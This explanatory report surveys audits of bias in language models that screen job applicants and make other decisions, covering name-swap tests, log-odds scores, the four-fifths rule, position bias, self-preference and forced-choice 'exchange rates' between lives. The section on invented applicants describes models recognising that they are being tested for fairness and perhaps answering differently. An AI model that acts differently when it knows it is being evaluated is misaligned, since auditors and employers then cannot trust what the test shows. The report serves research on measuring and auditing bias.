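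A third measure is the ratio of selection rates, 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79. American regulators have traditionally judged this ratio by the four-fifths rule. Under 1978 guidelines that were still in the federal code in 2024 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The model in the example falls just below that threshold. It would have passed if it had picked 555 women and 445 men, a ratio of 0.802.

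The guidelines never made four-fifths a rigid limit. A smaller gap can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. If an employer hires five of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more man would raise it to 0.8. In December 2026 the commission approved a rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The ratio is still useful for describing a gap, whatever its legal standing.

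The three measures can rank two cases differently, as a comparison of the invented model with the employers in Boston and Chicago shows:

| Measure | Invented model (56% and 44%) | Employers (9.65% and 6.45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 points | 3.2 points |
| Cohen's *h* | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The model is more biased than the employers by the first two measures, but less biased by the ratio. When few applicants succeed, a gap of three percentage points is a large part of an applicant's chances. The ratio is probably the most useful measure for someone looking for work, because it shows how many more applications they have to send.

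### How list order can produce the same figures

Suppose the researcher skips the third step and lists the applicants alphabetically, and the woman's name happens to come first in every pair, as Anna comes before Mark. A model that ignores sex but picks the first-listed applicant 56 per cent of the time will choose 560 women and 440 men. The difference, *h*, the ratio and the significance will all match those in the example.

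A less lopsided order can also mislead. If women come first in 800 of the 1,000 lists and the model picks the first-listed applicant 60 per cent of the time, it picks 480 women from those lists and 80 from the other 200, again 560 in total.

Exchanging the order separates the two influences. The table compares three invented models:

| What influences the model | Women picked when listed first (of 500) | Women picked when listed second (of 500) | Total in the balanced test (of 1,000) | Total if women were always first (of 1,000) |
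|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 280 | 280 | 560 | 560 |
| Position only | 280 | 220 | 500 | 560 |
| Both | 330 | 230 | 560 | 660 |

Nobody could tell the first two models apart without the exchange. The balanced total doesn't distinguish the first model from the third, so a good report also gives the results for each position. The third model picks the first-listed applicant 600 times out of 1,000, so position influences it more than sex does.

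Labels can mislead in the same way. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for the men and "Candidate B" for the women, several models slightly preferred Candidate A. The apparent preference for men disappeared when men and women were given each label equally often.

### Measuring a leaning in log-odds

Counting a model's picks discards information, because a model that gives Anna a 51 per cent probability and one that gives her 99 per cent may both answer "Anna". *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure that uses the probabilities. The Anthropic team had a language model write scenarios that end in a yes-or-no question about one person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, with "yes" always the better outcome for that person. They checked the scenarios by hand and kept 70. They then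 wrote a version of each for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 questions.

For each question, Tamkin and colleagues calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as the next word. They then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute added to the log-odds, compared with a 60-year-old white man, and called this the discrimination score. Zero means no difference, and a positive score means better treatment than the baseline. A score of 1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but 0.90 only to 0.96, since 0.90 is already close to 1. Because the design covered every combination of attributes, averaging the differences within each scenario gave nearly the same estimates as the regression.

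Tamkin's team tested Claude 2, which is long out of date, but Havinga used the same 9,450 questions to test decision models in October 2026. The method requires access to the probabilities of a model's answers, which makers don't always provide. "Yes" and "no" must also account for nearly all of the probability, and in Tamkin's test their combined share averaged more than 99 per cent.

### When averages and top answers disagree

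An audit based on probabilities and one based on top answers can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95 per cent when women apply for a loan and 85 per cent when equally qualified men do. The discrimination score is 1.2, which is large, but if the software acts on the top answer, everyone gets the loan. The opposite can happen with ties. With the cue worth 0.10, the average was nearly neutral, but the option with the cue won every time.

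The two measures can give opposite results. If Anna's probabilities in three ties with Mark are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.30, her average is 0.45, which favours Mark, but she is the top answer in two of the three.

Havinga found a wide gap of this kind when asking models to guess who had written a child's phrase that gave no clue to the writer's gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash put an average probability of 0.59 on "girl" rather than "boy". When its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it was "girl" 89 per cent of the time.

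Havinga recommends that auditors measure the same model output that the application uses. If an employer's software acts on the top answer, the employer needs to know how often changing the name changes that answer. The probabilities are still worth recording because they can reveal a bias that would affect decisions if the threshold changed.

### Real applications to a Texas school district

Most tests of models use invented applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, started from real ones. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and analysed the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. They gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it for a summary and ratings from 1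 to 5, including one for whether to hire the person. An earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes the design in detail.

They first calculated the ratio of selection rates, which New York City requires in audits of hiring software. The ratio depended on which scores counted as success. GPT-3.5 selected black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones when only a 5 counted, but less often when a 4 also counted. When a 3 counted too, it selected the groups at nearly equal rates.

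The estimates were also very uncertain. About 80 of the 801 applicants were Hispanic and about 310 were white. If exactly a quarter of each group had earned the top rating, the ratio would have been 1.0, but its 95 per cent interval would have run from about 0.65 to 1.53. The data would therefore have been compatible with both a serious violation of the four-fifths rule and a strong preference for Hispanic applicants. Even a precise ratio could not have shown whether equally qualified applicants were treated unequally, since the applicants in one group may have been better qualified.

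The researchers then ran a swap test. They made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. This produced more than 6,400 files. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed other clues to race or sex, such as a mention of a husband. Each applicant served as their own comparison, so differences in merit cancelled out.

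The eleven models in the published study rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. According to the study's supplemental material, these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest effects when only the highest rating counts. The researchers tried variations only on GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

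The supplement also gives the selection-rate ratios for the real applicants under every model. The ratios vary widely, largely because some models score applicants more strictly than others, but almost every model would raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some threshold. An employer could pass or fail that test by changing the threshold, even if the model's response to a name stayed the same.

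### What a difference between names leaves unexplained

A swap test compares a model's inputs with its outputs, so it can't show which stage of training or line in a system prompt produced a leaning. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the leanings they found come from post-training meant to correct bias, but they call the cause unclear. A before-and-after comparison like Bladon and Bent's could test that idea.

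A name may also signal more than race or sex. An employer who rejects Lakisha might be guessing that she grew up poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records, which list the mother's education, and found little relationship between the typical education of mothers who chose a name and the callbacks it received. Nor did a better address help applicants with black names more than those with white names, as it might have if employers had mainly been worried about class. This is fairly good evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, but a language model may have learned other associations. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate race from class. Gaebler and colleagues found that individual names made little difference beyond the group they signalled. This makes it unlikely that a few odd names produced the result, but it doesn't rule out an effect of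 class if all the names for one group suggest the same class.

A weak result may mean only that the model did not recognise the person's race or sex. In Tamkin's test, the effects of race were much smaller when a name implied it than when the text stated it. To check for this problem, Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the answers matched what the researchers had intended.

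A perfect score on a name-swap test has limited value, because software that deleted every name would pass even if other proxies for race and sex remained. Removing names, pronouns and colleges from the Texas files hardly changed the selection-rate ratios, and a simple statistical model could still infer race and sex from what remained about as well as before.

### Invented applicants and tests that models recognise

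Thirteen models wrote the 700 CVs in Rozado's experiment, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic profiles for each kind of decision. These CVs and profiles are easy to control, but they are tidier and more alike than the scanned résumés and rambling interviews that the Texas district received. A bias measured with them may be larger or smaller in real use.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five current models to rank four applicants with identical profiles but names associated with different races, and allowed ties. The models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also always tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. The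 models might have declared ties because they recognised a test, or simply because they read the same text four times.

The researchers therefore hid the comparison by putting applicants of different quality in the same list to be ranked. They arranged the lists so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Only 2 per cent of the models' open answers then mentioned a fairness test. But because no two applicants in a list are equal, the effect of a name can be measured only by averaging over many lists.

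A test that allows ties measures whether a model will rate equal candidates as tied. Rozado's test forbade ties, so it measured whom a model favours when it must choose. This is more relevant to an employer whose software accepts only one name.

The format can affect the result in other ways. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had models score résumés one at a time and also rank them in groups. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for five racial groups were within 0.05 points of each other, but their average ranks ranged from below 2 to 4.3 out of 5. Some of the spread in ranks may not be due to race, because the ranking test built each group's résumé from a different original.

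A finding of no bias is easier to interpret when we know how small a bias the test could detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. So although they found no significant bias, there could still be effects small enough to matter only in ties. They also caught themselves comparing ratings of different applications, an error these tests are meant to prevent. Rewording the instructions had seemed to lower black applicants' relative ratings by 0.32 points, but the groups had received different applications. On shared applications, the change was 0.01.

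### One step in a longer process

Bertrand and Mullainathan counted callbacks, not job offers or wages, and they covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, although many people find work through friends. Tests on models are even narrower. As far as Gaebler and colleagues know, the Texas district uses no algorithm to rate applicants, so the ratings in their study never affected anyone's career.

In a real company, software may choose who sees the advertisement, a model may score the CVs, and a manager may interview the ten highest scorers. Small gaps can compound across these stages. If men's rate of success is 90 per cent of women's at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73, which fails. A later stage can also offset an earlier one, as when the model prefers women and the manager prefers men. The EEOC told agencies in its guidelines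 to begin with the "total selection process" and usually to leave the separate steps alone if the total showed no adverse impact. A company could therefore avoid an investigation even if its manager had turned down a woman for being a woman.

To study the whole hiring process, an auditor needs the employer's records of who applied, who passed each stage and who got the job. The applicants in those records are real people who differ in merit, and there are often few of them, so the results are hard to interpret for the same reasons the Texas ratios were.

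## What tests on equal candidates have found

Most of the evidence about choices between equal candidates comes from tests of one model at a time on invented applicants. Since 2024, several large tests have found that language models slightly prefer women to equally qualified men. The results for race are less consistent, and a candidate's place in the list can matter more than gender or race.

### Choosing between two CVs

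Rozado's swap test on pairs of CVs covered 22 models and 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each profession. In 30,690 valid choices, the models picked the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and all 22 preferred women by a statistically significant margin. The models also chose women more often in every profession, though for carpenters the difference could have been chance. Neither larger models nor "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, were less biased than the others.

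The names must have caused the gap, because it disappeared when Rozado hid them and balanced the labels that replaced them. The gap widened when each CV had an extra line stating the candidate's gender, with women's share rising to 58.9 per cent.

Stereotypes explain part of the pattern. The models picked the woman more often in professions where women make up a larger share of workers in the United States. The correlation was 0.48, which accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation between professions. But the models also preferred women for jobs that men mostly do, where simply copying the labour market would have led them to prefer men. Something else seems to have raised women's chances in all professions.

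The gap almost vanished when the models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model's gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Rozado attributes this to a bias that comparing two people brings out and separate ratings hide. The coarse scale may also have helped to hide it, because a preference too weak to raise a rating from 8 to 9 can still decide a choice between two candidates rated 8.

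Position had a bigger effect than gender. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly preferred that position. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred the second. Being a woman raised the log-odds of being chosen by about 0.28, and being listed first raised them by about 0.55. If the two effects add up, a woman would be chosen about 70 per cent of the time when her CV comes first and 43 per cent when it comes second.

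The order of the options does not affect every model. Havinga asked decision models to guess who had written a child's phrase, then changed the order of the possible answers. This changed 30 per cent of the top answers from Kev, a small open model, but none of those from Cloudflare's clef-flash. Havinga suspects that clef-flash scores each option regardless of its place in the list.

### Favourable and unfavourable outcomes

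In a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado extended the swap test beyond hiring. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. Being chosen brought a benefit in twelve of them, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and a harm in the other twelve, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest.

For favourable outcomes, the models picked the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. Removing the line that stated gender but keeping the names reduced this to 54.1 per cent. For unfavourable outcomes, they picked the woman 48.7 per cent of the time. The only unfavourable decision that showed a significant gap by itself was who to blame for a conflict in a relationship, where the models picked the man more often.

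A general bias in favour of women would not easily explain this asymmetry, because it should also have protected them from layoffs and evictions. The preference for the first-listed person was also weak or absent when the outcome was unfavourable. Both preferences seem to appear mainly when a model has to choose who gets a favourable outcome, and it is unclear why.

Ethnicity mattered much less. For favourable outcomes, the models as a group picked white candidates slightly less often than black, Asian and Hispanic ones. The effect size, Cramér's *V*, was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference disappeared when names were the only signal of ethnicity.

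### Scoring 361,000 applicants

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) made groups of candidates equal on average instead of matching candidates in pairs. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from real-world patterns. They also assigned names at random, so no group was better qualified overall. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100. The table compares each group with white men. The last column assumes that an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants did.

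| Group | Average score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

An audit of race alone would have missed most of this. Black candidates overall scored just 0.074 points below white candidates, because the high scores of Black women offset the low scores of Black men.

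GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average penalty of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that about one Black man in seventeen lost five points and the rest lost nothing. Even a small average gap could therefore decide who gets a job, because someone who drops from 80 to 75 would rank below an equal candidate who kept the 80.

The team later tested four more models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The team's summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below white men with the same qualifications.

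### Models built to make decisions

In yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time, five of Havinga's six decision models favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. The sixth, Liquid AI's d1, had a gap of 0.018, which could be due to chance. Changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of each model's 3,150 top answers. Most of these changes were from no to yes, although Perplexity's model changed in both directions and d1 more often changed from yes to no.

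Age sometimes had more influence than gender. For IBM's granite-switch, each extra decade of age lowered the log-odds by 0.04, which adds up to 0.32 over the 80 years between the youngest and oldest people in the test. That is about four times the model's gender gap, though age may be relevant to some of these decisions. Nearly all the differences by race favoured people who were not white.

Havinga also checked whether the makers' confidence threshold removes stereotypes, using 570 questions that can't be answered from the text. In one, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that there is not enough information.

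Granite-switch named a person in 347 of these questions, and 76 per cent of those answers matched the stereotype. A confidence threshold of 0.5 reduced the answers to 212 but raised the stereotyped share to 85 per cent. These figures imply that about two thirds of the stereotyped answers passed the threshold, compared with about two fifths of the others. For Perplexity's model, the share rose from 81 to 100 per cent, though only 16 answers remained. For d1, it fell from 72 to 67 per cent. TypeSafe's Jev never named a person.

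Confidence measures how strongly a model favours an answer, and a stereotype can make it favour one strongly without evidence. The confidence threshold worked much better on the decisions about loans, visas and similar matters. Of the pairs in which changing a man to a woman altered the top answer, only one had both answers above the threshold.

### Text-matching models that preferred white men

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which convert each text into a long list of numbers rather than writing answers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can rank résumés by how closely their lists match that of a job description.

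The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put a name at the top of each résumé. They took the 10 per cent of résumés closest to each job description and checked whether each group had its expected share of them. White names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of the tests for race, and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men did better in 51.9 per cent of the tests for gender, and women in 11.1 per cent.

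In comparisons by both race and gender, white men beat Black men in all 27 tests, but white women beat white men slightly more often than they lost to them. Black women did better than Black men in two thirds of the tests. Both this study and An's found low rankings for Black men, though their results for women conflict.

The result for race also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used equally frequent names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 per cent of the tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. Much of the apparent preference for white people may therefore have been a preference for familiar names. Either preference would put a Black applicant with a rare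 name at a disadvantage, but a preference for familiar names would come from how often names happen to appear in the text rather than from a learned racial bias.

Tests of chatbots have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts. They found that different signals of the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so the choice of signal affected both the size and direction of the measured bias.

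### Why the results point in different directions

The type of model could explain the difference. All three embedding models were built from Mistral 7B, a base model, and then trained mainly to match related texts. They had little of the post-training that shapes how a chatbot treats people. If pretraining text favours white men and post-training counteracts this, embedding models should favour them more clearly than chatbots do.

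But a single chatbot can also favour men in one task and women in another. He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, gave four models the abstracts of 660 research articles and asked them to pick the ten most relevant references from a list. The references were real, but He had replaced the authors with invented all-male or all-female teams. GPT-4o picked men's papers disproportionately often when the list contained more of one gender than the other, but showed no gap when the numbers were equal. In Rozado's and An's experiments, GPT-4o favoured women. A fixed attitude towards women can't easily explain all three results.

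The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a person, varying both the person and the wording of the advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of people who were not white. Because the models rated how well the job suited the person, a low score might partly be a prediction that the employer would treat that person badly.

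The remaining explanation is the models' release dates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they made four pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Each model had to decide whether to offer a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

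GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, and for men 1.92 points more often than for women. None of the later models significantly favoured white people or men. Nine of these 13 models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these gaps were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

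This large apparent change is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5, but An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. Both teams tested entry-level jobs and used names to signal gender, but An's team asked for a score out of 100, while Gao's asked for yes or no. They may also have tested different versions, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. Whatever the reason for the different results, a model's date is not enough to predict which gender it will favour.

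### Did the makers overcorrect?

Several of these researchers suspect that companies overcorrected when they tried to remove a bias against women and minorities. Gaebler and colleagues suggest this explanation for the Texas applications, VoxDev mentions it as one of two likely causes, and Gao and colleagues think it fits the change after 2023.

Suppose a base model leans towards Mark by 0.10 in log-odds. Under the formula for post-training, a difference in rewards that adds 0.10 to Anna's side would cancel the leaning. If it adds 0.38, she ends up 0.28 ahead, which is about the size of the preference in Rozado's hiring experiment. Engineers who reward answers favourable to women, and never measure how the model chooses between equal candidates, have no particular reason to stop at 0.10.

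Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested, which had the least post-training of this kind, preferred white and male names. Gao and colleagues found that models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, as might happen if one round of training had shifted both preferences. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap, which Gao and colleagues read as a sign that the methods have matured. Other recent models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names.

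Most of the models in An's study scored Black men below white men. The hypothesis does not easily explain this, because companies that worried about racism would presumably have tried to protect Black men. Perhaps the companies corrected too much for gender and too little for race, but a hypothesis that allows for this can explain almost any result.

A preference for women could also come from pretraining. Havinga points out that people often have a positive but paternalistic attitude towards women, which psychologists call benevolent sexism, and models may learn it from text people wrote. Kev's starting model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, already judged harm to men more acceptable than harm to women. This is only weak evidence against the view that fairness training created every leaning in women's favour, because the model's answers to another set of questions often changed with the order of the options.

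Rozado adds that much pretraining text comes from media and universities, where arguments for correcting past injustice are common. A model could learn to prefer disadvantaged groups from such text before its makers made any corrections.

Confirming the overcorrection hypothesis would take an experiment that only a developer, or researchers with a fully open model, could run. They would measure which gender the base model favours when candidates are equal, then post-train it twice, once with all the usual examples and once without those meant to prevent discrimination. If makers overcorrected, the base model and the version without the fairness examples should both favour men, while the full version should favour women. If the base model already favours women, there was no bias against them to overcorrect. If both post-trained versions end up favouring women equally, the cause is something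 else in post-training, perhaps what annotators like.

Even a positive result would not show what the makers intended, though their instructions to annotators and internal test results might. Havinga found no decision model whose maker describes the gender gap as deliberate.

### Résumés that the model wrote itself

One of the largest biases in hiring tests is models' preference for their own writing, not for a particular sex or race. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each began with a short summary of the applicant's career, and the researchers had several models write a new summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so the two "applicants" differed only in the writing.

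Across the major models, self-preference ranged from 67 to 82 per cent. These figures are gaps between two probabilities, so 82 means the model picked its own text about 91 times in 100 and the human text 9 times. In log-odds that is about 2.3, eight times the effect of a woman's name in Rozado's hiring experiment.

The models may simply write better summaries, and in some jobs good writing is a relevant attribute. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone and vocabulary, and by asking 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. A strong preference remained, exceeding 80 per cent for GPT-4o. Neither method captures everything that makes a summary good, but the missing features would have to matter a great deal to explain a gap this large.

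Preferences between models were less regular. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of Meta's Llama by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28. GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own text over other models'. Earlier research suggests that models favour their own text more strongly when they are better at recognising it.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting. The underlying comparisons used only résumé summaries, so the effect may be smaller when models read whole résumés.

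Calling this leaning a prejudice of the makers would be odd, because GPT-4o could rank people who write their own résumés lower even if nobody at OpenAI disliked them. Still, Anna could lose to Mark because he happened to use the same chatbot as the employer, and a test that swapped only their names would not reveal it.

### One applicant and many

In Rozado's hiring experiment, a man tied with a woman had a 43.1 per cent chance of being picked instead of 50 per cent. In ten such ties, he could expect to win 4.3 instead of 5, and nothing in his own record would look suspicious. Over 10,000 ties, men would get 690 fewer jobs than if coin tosses decided.

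The gaps are smaller in tests that mix strong and weak applicants, partly because most decisions are not ties. If one decision in ten were a tie and gender had no effect on the rest, the gap of 13.8 percentage points between women and men would shrink to about 1.4 points overall, similar to the gaps in An's study. But close calls are more common near the end of a search because, as Rozado notes, employers usually narrow the field to a few finalists with similar qualifications.

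A gap of one or two points can still affect many people. VoxDev estimates that GPT-3.5's leanings, if applied to entry-level jobs across the United States, would benefit about 820,000 white women and 190,000 Black women and disadvantage about 150,000 Black men. This estimate assumes that the whole labour market uses one old model and one cut-off score, so it is only a rough guide to the scale.

The effect is also uneven across applicants, which an average doesn't show. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, changing the name made no difference to GPT-3.5's answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In the other 6 per cent, only one of the two applicants got an interview, and about two thirds of the time it was the one with the white name. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so the same application should get the same answer each time.

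Position bias can add up in the same way if employers list applicants alphabetically, because someone called Abbott would come before someone called Young in every tie between them. At the rate in Rozado's hiring experiment, Abbott would win 63.5 per cent of those ties. Shuffling the list for every decision would spread the advantage of coming first among the applicants.

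## What a system should do when the options are equal

In Rozado's hiring experiment, a model had to name one of two applicants, as it must whenever an employer's software accepts only a name. An employer could instead accept "no preference" as an answer and break ties by its own rule. How much this would help depends on what a forced choice measures, and the best-known dispute about that concerns choices between lives.

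### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to compare outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and saving a child from terminal illness. They described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times with the outcomes in each order.

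They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often a model picks that outcome. The utility of an outcome *x* varies from answer to answer around a mean *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices form a consistent ranking. It predicted them better for larger models.

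To compare lives, the team varied the country and the number of people saved, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. Since ln 1 is zero, one Japanese life has the utility *b*<sub>J</sub>. Setting this equal to the utility of *N* American lives gives

*N* = exp( (*b*<sub>J</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>) / *a*<sub>US</sub> ).

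For GPT-4o, *N* was about 10, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model was "willing to trade off" lives at that rate.

The exponential can turn a modest leaning into a large ratio. Suppose that *b*<sub>J</sub> is 1.15 higher than *b*<sub>US</sub> and each outcome has a variance of 1. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life 79 per cent of the time. The exchange rate would be 10 if *a*<sub>US</sub> is 0.5, but only 3.2 if *a*<sub>US</sub> is 1. A model whose answers hardly respond to the number of lives will therefore have an extreme exchange rate, even if its leaning between the two countries is no stronger.

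A model can show indifference even when it is forced to choose. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret always answering "A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders gives each option half the choices. If GPT-4o had answered the questions about lives this way, the exchange rates should have come out near one.

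### When "no preference" is an option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. They tested every pair in both directions and ran three trials. On a four-point scale, where every answer favoured one country, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

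The two results are compatible. A model can score the neutral answer much higher than either country and still score one country slightly higher than the other. It will then answer "no preference" when it can and name the higher-scoring country when it can't. Similarly, in the post-training example, a reward for suggesting a coin toss left the odds between Anna and Mark unchanged.

Khan and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, since it gives neutral answers when the format allows them. But calling its other answers "largely constructed responses" to the format doesn't explain why they rank some countries above others. A four-point scale doesn't favour any country, so the ranking must have come from something the model learned. The neutral answers may also come from training, if post-training rewarded statements that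 all lives are equal.

The exchange rates change with the task a model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices in five settings: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. A figure such as "ten to one" therefore describes a model in one setting.

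The rankings also don't seem to motivate models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, if their essay or translation won a competition. AI judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead added a plea to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time.

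This is reassuring for anyone who fears that models will act on such preferences unprompted, but less so for hiring, because software that accepts only a name as an answer forces exactly the same choice. Newer models also produce rankings when forced to choose. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It leaves refusals out of the scores, so a model's ranking doesn't show how often it declined to choose.

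### One kidney and two patients

If a model is allowed to decline to choose, it also matters whether it declines in the right cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios that earlier researchers had given to people. In each, two patients need the only available kidney, and they differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many family members depend on them.

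When they had to name a patient, people chose the less popular one about 17 per cent of the time, and the models did so between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the time. When they could flip a coin instead, people used that option in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with a statement such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

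The team also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions by each person. Before this training, none of the models ever chose to toss a coin. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also failed to toss a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed one.

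The test was difficult because the models received descriptions of the two patients but no information about who was deciding, so they couldn't distinguish someone who often tosses coins from someone who never does. Two much simpler programs trained on the same decisions predicted 66.6 and 64.4 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 65.8 per cent for the best language model, so the data may be limiting accuracy. Whatever the cause, a hospital or employer can't assume that a model trained to express indecision will do so when two people are tied.

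In a similar study, most of the 19 model configurations did the opposite and chose a random decision almost every time. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who needed a kidney and were alike except that one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs, and had since stopped. Among human participants, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models also considered it more unfair to count the past behaviour than people did, with an average rating of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9.

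Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, attribute the contrast to the scenario, in which only one difference remained and the models did not act on it. Many of the models were also newer, which could partly explain the contrast.

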